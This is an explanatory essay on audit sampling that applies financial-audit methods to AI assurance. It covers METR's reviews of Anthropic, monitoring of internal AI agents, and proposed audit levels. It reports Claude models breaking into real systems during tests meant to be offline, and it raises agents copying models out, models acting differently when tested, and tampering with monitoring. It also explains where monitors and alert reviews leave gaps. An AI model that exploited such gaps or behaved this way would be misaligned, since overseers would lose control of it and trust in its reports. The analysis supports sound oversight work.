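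None of these studies could measure what share of all violations the method catches, because nobody knew how many there were. To measure that, researchers could plant known violations in a copy of a log and count how many the program and a conventional audit each find.

### What stays hidden

A program can't flag an action that no system recorded, such as an engineer copying a file directly onto a server that keeps no log. Jans and colleagues note that companies often switch off part of their logging because logging uses computing power. The auditor therefore has to check which servers and periods the log covers before interpreting a clean result.

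The company may also be able to edit the log. Jans and colleagues set this possibility aside in a footnote, arguing that any kind of audit would be vulnerable to it. But some logs are much easier to alter than others. A company can send each entry, as the system writes it, to storage that someone else controls. It can also give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor who kept a copy of the latest one would notice. Neither measure helps if the system never wrote the entry or if the entry was false from the start.

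One person can also use two accounts. If Ana knows Ben's password, she can approve her own change from his account, and the two accounts will still match two different people on the staff list.

Approvals given without reading the change also pass, even when the program checks every sign-off. The program can flag suspiciously fast approvals, for example if change 105 was long and Chen approved it within seconds, but it can't detect whether someone who left the page open for ten minutes was reading it.

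Mistakes in the program's rules are particularly dangerous because they affect every item in the same way. Suppose the server records times in UTC and the ticket system uses New York time, which is five hours behind in winter. A change goes live at 18:00 UTC, or 13:00 in New York, and a colleague approves it at 15:00 New York time. A program that ignores time zones compares 15:00 with 18:00 and passes the change, although the approval was two hours late. It will also pass every other approval that was less than five hours late.

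Another easy mistake is matching by ticket instead of by change. An engineer could get a one-line fix approved and attach nine more changes to the same ticket, and all ten would pass. The auditor can catch many such errors by first running the program on invented entries with known faults, then checking some of the passed changes by hand. Rajendran recommends repeating the tests regularly where a language model does part of the work, because a new version of the model can suddenly change the results.

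### When the program flags too much

Suppose a company has 100,000 transactions a year and the program flags 1% of them. At 15 minutes each, investigating all 1,000 flags would take 250 hours. At a BPM (business process management) Conference, Mieke Jans acknowledged that conformance checking flags more deviations than auditors can inspect by hand. Auditors then have to go back to sampling or find a partly automated way to separate harmless exceptions from real anomalies.

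Sampling from the flags is still much more likely to find a violation than sampling from all transactions. If 50 of the 1,000 flags are real violations, a random sample of 59 flags has a 96% chance of including at least one. If the auditor drew the 59 from all 100,000 transactions, the chance of including at least one of those 50 would be only 3%.

But the auditor can't estimate the total number of violations precisely from the sample. If three of the 59 sampled flags are real violations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 140 among all 1,000 flags. If only one of the 1,000 is a serious fraud, the sample has a 6% chance of including it. The auditor also learns nothing about the 99,000 transactions that the program passed. Even if the auditor examines 59 of those and finds no violations, the true rate among the 99,000 could be as high as 4.9%, or about 4,900 transactions.

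The auditor can reduce the work by grouping flags with the same cause. If 600 of the 1,000 come from an automated account that makes routine updates, and the policy exempts those updates, the auditor can add the exemption to the program and investigate the other 400 in 100 hours. Auditors could handle Vienna's exempt orders the same way. The exemption needs its own check, because an engineer with access to the automated account could use it to bypass the rule.

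Auditors can also rank transactions. Chiu (2018), in *Exploring new audit evidence*, used a non-profit organisation's records to try a framework that directs auditors to transactions with large amounts and high risk scores. This approach suits payments better than software changes, which have no recorded value.

### Running the test all year

Once the auditor has written the program, it can run every day instead of once a year, which is known as continuous auditing. The 1,000 flags then arrive at about four per working day, while people still remember what happened. Daily testing also makes late approvals harder to hide. If the program records each missing approval on the day of the release and a manager adds the approval in December, the auditor can see from the earlier record that it was added late.

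A badly tuned program also creates problems every day. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* describes "alarm floods", in which false positives can incapacitate an audit department.

Internal auditors are better placed than external auditors to test every transaction because they have permanent access to the company's systems. Jans and Eulerich (2022) note in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* that an external auditor can use the internal department's findings, with additional checks, or run a single analysis during the annual audit. An external auditor who uses the internal findings should also examine what the company did about the flagged transactions, because a daily test whose results nobody reads is itself a control that exists only on paper.

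### Regulators and audit firms

In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on "technology-assisted analysis", its term for analysing electronic information with software, and the SEC approved them that August. The PCAOB set them to apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The amendments don't require auditors to use such software, but they specify what auditors must do when they use it.

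Under the amendments, an auditor who uses criteria to select items when testing the accounts must consider whether those items point to an error or to a weak control. So an auditor who scans all payments for wrong amounts and finds 300 without approval can't ignore the missing approvals. A procedure that serves two purposes has to meet the objectives of both. Auditors must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and gives them, such as a file of bank transactions, because the company could have changed it.

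Large UK audit firms told the FRC in 2023 that technology would reduce their use of sampling, mostly in direct tests of transactions and balances. One firm expected sampling to become a "last resort" in those tests. The firms still expected to sample when testing controls, partly because sampling may remain the most efficient way to establish that a control works. Many clients' data was also too poor for automated analysis, and some firms had trouble recruiting people with the right skills.

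The efficiency argument for sampling is strong for a manager's monthly review, which happens only 12 times a year and requires the auditor to judge the quality of the work. It is much weaker for the approval rule if the company already keeps a reliable server log, because most of the work in matching 10,000 changes is writing the program once.

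## What audits of AI companies and systems have examined so far

AI assurance is the independent checking of claims about an AI system or its developer's safety practices. So far, reviewers have mostly worked with documents, statistics and answers the developer supplied. This evidence can show that a safeguard exists but seldom shows how often staff apply it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

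Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports with its arguments about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews parts of these reports. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section covered misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in Anthropic's models as of mid-July.

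METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic therefore chose all the evidence, and METR drew no sample of its own. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether or not anyone applies the safeguards, but it may not be low for the next, stronger model.

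The reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. A reviewer who saw only the public version would have had less reason to doubt the monitoring.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the safeguards on internal use. They include automated monitoring after the fact, programs that block certain actions, and "PR reviews", in which someone checks a proposed code change before it becomes part of the product. These reviews resemble the software company's approval rule. A written description is enough to judge the design of such a check, but to test whether it works in practice, METR would have to sample changes from Anthropic's code records and read them alongside the reviewers' comments.

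### What more access added

METR has had more access in other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview staff. The review therefore used inspection and inquiry but not reperformance.

METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the sample size and the granularity of the questions. For example, if 20 people answer a survey and none reports a problem, the true share with a problem could still be 14%. And if respondents can only answer that a model can or can't replace a researcher,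 the results won't show whether it can do half the work.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Auditors who test controls, by contrast, treat an item without evidence as a deviation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

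METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved the deepest access so far. Four researchers spent 11 weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They used both internal data and interviews to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether staff apply the company's safeguards. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outside readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

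In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

By mid-October 2026, before METR published those two reviews, Anthropic had also announced that it would give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from people at security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed this as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He said they would reach only some areas and leave the rest as "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

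Krell is right if the six evaluators read only whatever they have time for. But if each read 50 randomly drawn records, the 300 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a lapse that affects 1% of records, regardless of the company's size. The evaluators would need a complete list of records and the right to choose which ones to read. Both matter more here than a larger team.

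They would also need to keep their access. METR accepts donations but no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR therefore doesn't depend on fees the way Gujarat's pollution auditors did. But Mother Jones points out that company policy still determines what evaluators may see, so they are far less independent than bank examiners.

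### Traffic and transcripts that nobody checked

Two of Anthropic's own disclosures show why a complete list matters. In the first, filters that block requests for help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate the answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

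An auditor who sampled from the filters' log would have found nothing wrong, because the contractors' traffic never entered it. Sampling would have missed TD Bank's unmonitored payments for the same reason. An auditor could have found the gap by listing every route to the models and sending one forbidden request through each. The audit's timing within those 11 months would have made little difference. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, covered a month in which the gap was open, but it was about AI agents that the companies used internally.

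Anthropic later used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

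It made sense to read all 62, since they had no obvious innocent explanation. The random 30 support a weaker conclusion. If Anthropic drew them from the 378 and found no problems, as many as about 34 of the 378 transcripts could still be problematic, at 95% confidence. The larger uncertainty is how many harmful exchanges the model failed to flag, and reading more of the flagged ones can't reduce it. Anthropic concluded that other, similar failures were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

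The second disclosure was that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability that were supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. But to save time it had used an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed these only in August, while gathering material to share with METR for an outside check, and found a fourth incident among them.

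Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A random sample of one million transcripts, by contrast, would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. Finding all four again is some evidence that the scan works, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would also find all four about 6% of the time.

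Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. An auditor would want to know which uses this monitoring doesn't cover.

### Annual audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

METR reviews Anthropic with the company's permission, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether companies meet legal duties such as acting on reports of illegal content, explaining recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see) and assessing risks to society. Burnat and Davidson modelled their simulation on this kind of repeated reporting.

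The platform chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial audits. The law limits this conflict somewhat, for example by barring a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

Under the European Commission's 2024 delegated regulation, auditors assess the platform's internal controls, analyse its data, and run tests, including experiments on algorithmic systems. An auditor can thus examine a written policy on illegal content and also submit a report of such content to see how the platform responds. Auditors who use samples must make them representative, taking into account the period under audit and any relevant changes to the service during it. Like the international audit standard, the regulation sets no minimum sample size.

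The rule about changes can greatly affect whether an audit detects a failure. Suppose a platform introduces a new system for handling complaints two months before the end of the audit year, and the new system mishandles 10% of them. If complaints arrive at a steady rate, a random sample of 25 from the whole year has a 34% chance of including a mishandled one. If the auditor takes 12 of the 25 from the last two months, the chance rises to at least 72%.

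Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, covering roughly the first year the duties applied. The accounting firm EY audited Google's services, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in checking AI systems, audited Wikipedia. The regulation requires auditors to describe the procedures behind each conclusion, so readers can see which conclusions rest on written policies and which rest on cases the auditor tested.

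Some auditors in the first round gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. That is understandable, because the Commission has stronger powers to obtain evidence, but it means the audits provided the least information on the duties where someone already suspected a breach.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

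The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The figures usually come from past applications, which can include applications to other employers that use the same tool. The audit therefore measures what the tool did, but it doesn't show whether a particular employer follows the law.

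For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the rules cover only tools that largely determine a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used such a tool, but 9% if 200 did. Neither the researchers nor job applicants had a list of the employers the law covered. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool and post nothing.

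The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to an audit of the department's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025.

Both reviews covered the same companies, so sampling can't explain the difference. The city's reviewers either missed problems or defined violations more leniently. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the city found, the city recognised about 6% of them. At that rate, even if it had reviewed ten times as many companies, it would have missed most of their violations.

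The city relied largely on complaints to find violations, and the comptroller's auditors also tested how it handled them. They called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and about three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in the law's first two years. Someone reading only the complaint records could have taken the low number as a sign of good compliance.

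Wright and co-authors covered far more employers than the comptroller did, but they could see only what each employer had posted. The comptroller's audit is better evidence that a documented control was not working, because the comptroller could examine the city's own work and test its complaint line. Neither study can be used to estimate how many employers in the city break the law.

### The White House accord of September 2026

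On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

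- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

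The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's text, which says that the external assessments should establish whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". In auditing terms, this means testing how controls operate as well as how they are designed, so a well-written policy alone should not be enough to pass.

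But the accord contains no rules on sampling. It doesn't specify which occasions the auditor should examine, what period the sample should cover, who should select it or how many failures are acceptable. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help decide what their auditors look for.

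Two auditors could therefore both meet the terms of the accord with very different evidence. Suppose a required safety review is skipped 5% of the time. An auditor who follows one randomly chosen case from start to finish has a 5% chance of finding a skipped review, while one who draws 59 cases at random from a complete log has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Both could truthfully report that they had assessed whether the review operates as intended.

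The accord came without dates, but the White House published some on December 3, 2026, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
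| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines also limits what they can test at first. If a company introduces its minimum standards at the end of January, the auditor will have no record of how staff apply them until later in the year. A six-month review period, the short end of the usual range for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, could end no earlier than the end of July. Auditors could test older controls sooner, but an early 2027 report on the new standards will mostly concern their design.

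Supporters see the accord as a quick way to get all the leading American developers to accept outside checks. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

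The accord's main weakness is that a company can break its promise without breaking a law. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the approach as light regulation that relies on companies to police themselves. The accord would let a company that dislikes its auditor's plan to sample from server logs look for another auditor who is content with interviews.

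Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assurance she discusses, so stricter requirements for auditors could bring it business. Her question is still fair, because the accord provides for no counterpart to the PCAOB's inspections. Nobody would routinely check the work of the auditors that AI companies hire.

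## Proposals for sampling in AI assurance, with a worked example

The White House accord calls for outside assessments of whether AI companies' controls operate as intended, but it sets no sample size, period or selection method. Researchers have published several proposals that could help auditors choose these. They differ in what the auditor would examine, and none includes a complete sampling plan.

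### What auditors would examine

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which commit them to measures such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own framework. Many commitments are vague, so the developer would first break each one into objectives and controls. In one invented example, the objective is to keep a safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after the model's release. Five controls support this objective, including a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release. The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not.

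A yes-or-no mark doesn't show partial compliance. If staff held the meeting after six of eight releases, a reviewer could defend either answer. The result also depends on which evidence the reviewer examines. In the "minimalist" version, the reviewer reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, which describe how the developer intends to govern itself. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that this gives limited assurance about what staff do. Their comprehensive version adds staff interviews, system logs and tests of live systems.

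Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, would have a team inside the company do the checking and report to the board. Besides auditing models, the team would carry out two kinds of audit that concern the organisation:

- **System-level audits** test whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in live operation.
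- **Governance-level audits** test whether the right people make decisions, such as approving a release, with the right information.

Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they are also the easiest to pass with documents alone. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but staff had not fixed known weaknesses in its software.

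Some of the proposed tests look for signs that a rule has made a difference. An auditor could search for occasions when the safety framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite documented, unresolved concerns. A framework that has never stopped anything may exist only on paper, but perhaps no model has come close to the limits it sets.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to assess the whole company. Their concern is that an audit can be right about one system and still give the wrong impression of the developer. A public chatbot may have strong filters, for example, while staff use an internal model with none. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give very rough cost estimates:

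| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems and processes outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
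| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they would probably miss a control that staff ignore. AAL-2 auditors could find it if they examined the right area. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

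*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether staff understand research that AI has largely produced. The auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and questions the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect, though nobody has to explain a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can. If the team fails, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

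Unlike reperformance, this kind of oral examination could reveal that someone approved a change without reading it, even if the change was sound, because that person will struggle to explain it. The main weakness is that people can study beforehand, so Bodkin and colleagues would give little notice and look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it.

They also found signs that reviews are becoming less thorough. In the open-source AI projects they studied, people reviewed about 80% of ordinary code changes with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and in mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines on these changes fell by more than half. An auditor who only counted reviews would have missed this drop. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so the figures suggest less attention but don't prove it.

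### How often they would look

Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for developers that want more than the minimum. They warn that a fixed schedule may lead to "review-time behavior", in which staff follow the rules around the expected date. If releases trigger the reviews instead, this behavior makes staff most careful when a mistake could matter most. But problems can grow unnoticed if releases are far apart.

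Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits suitable for governance and stable systems. The audit team might return every three or six months after a serious incident or where the risk is highest. It could review an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks, and automated tests could run continuously on controls such as logging. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit of one model's filters would describe an outdated model for roughly 255 of the next 365 days.

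Brundage and colleagues would also check things more often the faster they change. They would audit governance every six or twelve months, add reviews around events such as releases, and monitor settings continuously. They add that an audit's conclusion should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. If the developer loosens a filter the week after the audit, customers should not be able to rely on the old result.

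### How they would choose what to test

In the compliance proposal, the reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective, so the sampling unit is a whole control. Suppose staff apply four of five controls every time and skip the fifth on a quarter of occasions. A reviewer who picks two controls at random has a 40% chance of including the faulty one. If the reviewer then checks two random occasions for each control, the overall chance of finding a skipped occasion is about 18%. With so few controls, it would be better to test all five.

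Gomez and colleagues would choose which areas to audit by risk, in a plan that the board approves. Areas rated low-risk may wait two or three years. This directs effort to the most dangerous areas, but it relies on ratings that may be wrong. The proposal sets no sample sizes for individual items, and neither do Brundage and colleagues. At AAL-2, their auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests. For the highest levels, they propose random sampling of logs to check whether the company has withheld anything, and AAL-4 would include unannounced inspections.

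The comprehension proposal has the most explicit sampling plan. Auditors do a set number of audits each period, such as a quarter. They may choose work because it is important, because there are warning signs that nobody reviewed it, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues want a portion to be random or stratified across teams so that results are comparable over time. They calculate that auditors need 17 random audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if staff don't understand 25% of the work, and 90 if staff don't understand 5% of it.

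Those figures apply only if the auditors draw all 17 at random. If they draw five at random and choose 12 for other reasons, the random five have a 76% chance of including a failure. The other 12 might do better or worse than random picks, depending on how well the warning signs predict failures. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent rather than concentrated in one overstretched team.

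The plan has two useful safeguards against evading bad results. Auditors may drop a piece of work after a preliminary look unless they drew it at random. If the meeting doesn't happen within the time limit, the developer must hold back the work as if the team had failed.

### A design for a developer with two rules

Suppose a developer requires its safety team to sign off on every model release. It also runs a program that monitors the AI agents its staff use, and a person must review every alert. In one year, the developer makes eight releases and the program raises 40,000 alerts.

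The auditor should first write down what would count as a failure. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim is auditable only if the policy, scope, records and decision rule are settled before the check. For this developer, a valid sign-off might have to predate the release and cover the released version of the model. A valid review might require a person to open the record of the agent's actions and enter a decision within two days.

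The auditor then examines all eight releases, because a random sample of two would have only a 25% chance of catching a single missing sign-off and would save little work. The list of releases should come from the system that deploys models, not from the safety team's files, and should include internal releases and changes to settings. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a modest change, such as loosening a filter, can greatly alter the risk. If the sign-off rule doesn't cover such changes, its design is weak even if staff always follow it.

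For each release, the auditor checks the time of the sign-off and compares the digital fingerprint of the model that staff tested with that of the model they released. The auditor also repeats some of the safety tests. Suppose each sign-off rests on 30 tests, and staff invented three of the results for one release. An auditor who repeats five tests per release has a 43% chance of including at least one of the invented results. With 15 tests, the chance is 89%. So even an auditor who checks every release has to decide how many tests to repeat for each one.

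There are too many alerts for a person to read them all. Suppose 120 went unreviewed, all among the 400 that arrived at weekends, when few staff were working. On Monday mornings a script closed any alert that was still open and marked it as reviewed. A program that matched alerts to review records would pass all 120, so a person has to open a sample of alerts and check whether they were really reviewed.

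Of all alerts, 0.3% went unreviewed, so a random sample of 59 would have about a 16% chance of including at least one of them. But within the weekend group the rate is 30%, so ten alerts drawn at random from that group would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. The auditor therefore examines 69 alerts, ten from the weekend group and 59 from the other 39,600. If staff had also failed to review 5% of the weekday alerts, the 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

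The ten sampled alerts should come from weekends across the whole year. Weekends average fewer than eight alerts each, so the 120 alerts with the problem could all fall on about 16 of the year's 52 weekends. In that case, an auditor who examined every alert from one randomly chosen weekend would have only about a 30% chance of seeing the problem.

This plan works because the auditor suspected weekends. The staff rota would be a good reason to suspect them, as would many reviews recorded within the same minute on a Monday. If the unreviewed alerts were scattered across the year, the ten would be of little use. Without a clue to where the problem lay, the auditor would need about 1,000 random alerts for a 95% chance of finding it.

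### Dates, logs and repeated reviews

The auditor could draw the sample twice a year, on dates the developer doesn't know in advance, and cover every day since the previous draw. Staff then couldn't prepare for a particular month or count on having until December to tidy the records. As in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, random dates help only if they stay secret.

The auditor should take the alerts from the monitoring program's raw log, not from a summary by the team that reviews them. The developer copies this log to storage it doesn't control as the program writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* distinguishes records that are intact from records that are complete. If someone removed the 120 alerts and then put a new digital signature on the shortened log, the signature would be valid even though the log was incomplete. The auditor can compare the log with another source, such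 as the computing system's count of agent sessions, to see whether the monitoring covered every session. If no such source exists, the auditor can't tell from the records whether it did.

The auditor also needs to repeat the reviews. For each of the 69 alerts, a qualified person reads what the agent did and decides on it before seeing the original reviewer's decision. This takes skill, and the sample has to allow for mistakes. If the auditor recognises only half of the false reviews, the ten weekend alerts have about an 80% chance of exposing the problem. The auditor would need about 22 weekend alerts to get back to 97%.

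Most alerts are probably harmless, so a repeated review will often fail to expose a careless reviewer. One solution is to plant alerts that show obvious misconduct. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and co-authors, in which a developer tells an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its normal oversight detects the sabotage. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of alerts without reading them, there is a 96% chance that they will dismiss at least one of 11 planted alerts. The planted alerts must look real, and a few senior people have to know about them so that nobody shuts down a system in response.

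If the auditor finds one unreviewed weekend alert, the next step is to look for the cause. In this example the auditor would find the script and could then examine all 400 alerts. At half an hour each, that would take 200 hours, which is reasonable once there is evidence of a problem but hard to justify beforehand.

### What carries over from financial auditing

The probability calculations are the same for alerts as for invoices, and the rules about complete lists, missing evidence and unpredictable timing also apply. But both depend on good records, which many AI developers may lack. Without a reliable log of alerts, the auditor has no population to sample from. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes documentation and logging in the field as often inadequate, and notes that AI auditors don't yet have the standard tools and measures that financial auditors use.

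The important events at an AI developer are also few and unlike one another. An auditor who finds valid sign-offs for all eight of a year's releases knows that staff followed the rule that year, but eight releases are weak evidence about the future. Even if the releases were alike, a developer that skipped sign-off 31% of the time would produce eight valid ones in a row about 5% of the time. In practice, a minor update is very different from a much more powerful model, and staff may be most tempted to skip sign-off for the model that competitors are racing to match.

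Controls can also change with each version of a model. Suppose the developer adjusts its monitoring at each of eight releases in a year, and each version produces about 5,000 alerts. A sample of 59 from the whole year contains about seven from each version. If reviewers skip 10% of the alerts under one version because the new display confuses them, seven alerts have only a 52% chance of including a skipped one. To raise that chance to 90% for every version, the auditor needs 22 alerts from each, or 176 in total. A financial auditor faces the same problem when a company replaces its accounting system, but companies rarely do that so often.

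Testing an automated control only once, as financial auditors do, doesn't work when the control is a filter that is itself an AI model. Gomez and colleagues note that such filters let through a measurable share of the requests they are meant to stop. If a filter misses 1% of forbidden requests, an auditor who tries one will usually see it blocked. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the auditor would need to try 299 different forbidden requests, chosen at random from the kinds that people might really send.

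The tolerable deviation rate is the hardest part of audit sampling to transfer to AI assurance. A rate of 5% may be sensible for approvals of ordinary payments, but for the AI developer it would mean accepting up to 2,000 unreviewed alerts a year, any one of which might show an agent copying a model to an outside server. No rate has been agreed for harms this severe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is not even a consensus on how large a change in a model should trigger a new audit.

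One could try to derive the rate from the harm. If one alert in 10,000 shows something dangerous, the developer gets four of these a year. If reviewers skip 5% of alerts at random, they will miss a dangerous one about every five years. If they skip 0.3%, the average gap between misses will be more than 80 years. A board could decide which of these it would accept. However, nobody knows with any confidence how many alerts show something dangerous, and people don't skip alerts at random. If reviewers skip more alerts at weekends, an agent that misbehaves mostly at weekends would escape review far more often than calculated here.

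Confidentiality can also make a sample incomplete. Logs may contain customers' data, trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. If the developer removes these records before the auditor draws the sample, the auditor can't detect lapses in the most sensitive work. It is better to sample from a complete list of record identification numbers and then limit who may read the selected records. Gomez and colleagues suggest "clean rooms", where a few approved auditors can examine sensitive material but can't copy it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if the developer refuses access without a good reason.

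Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good audit results may not hold in ordinary use.

### The objection that audits cost too much

Audits take money and the time of people who could be working on safety. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 comprehension audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the developer's staff about 150, not counting the work of giving auditors access to the developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" if teams face repeated interviews and requests for documents. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs stay the same however narrow the review is, which makes it harder for small companies to afford one.

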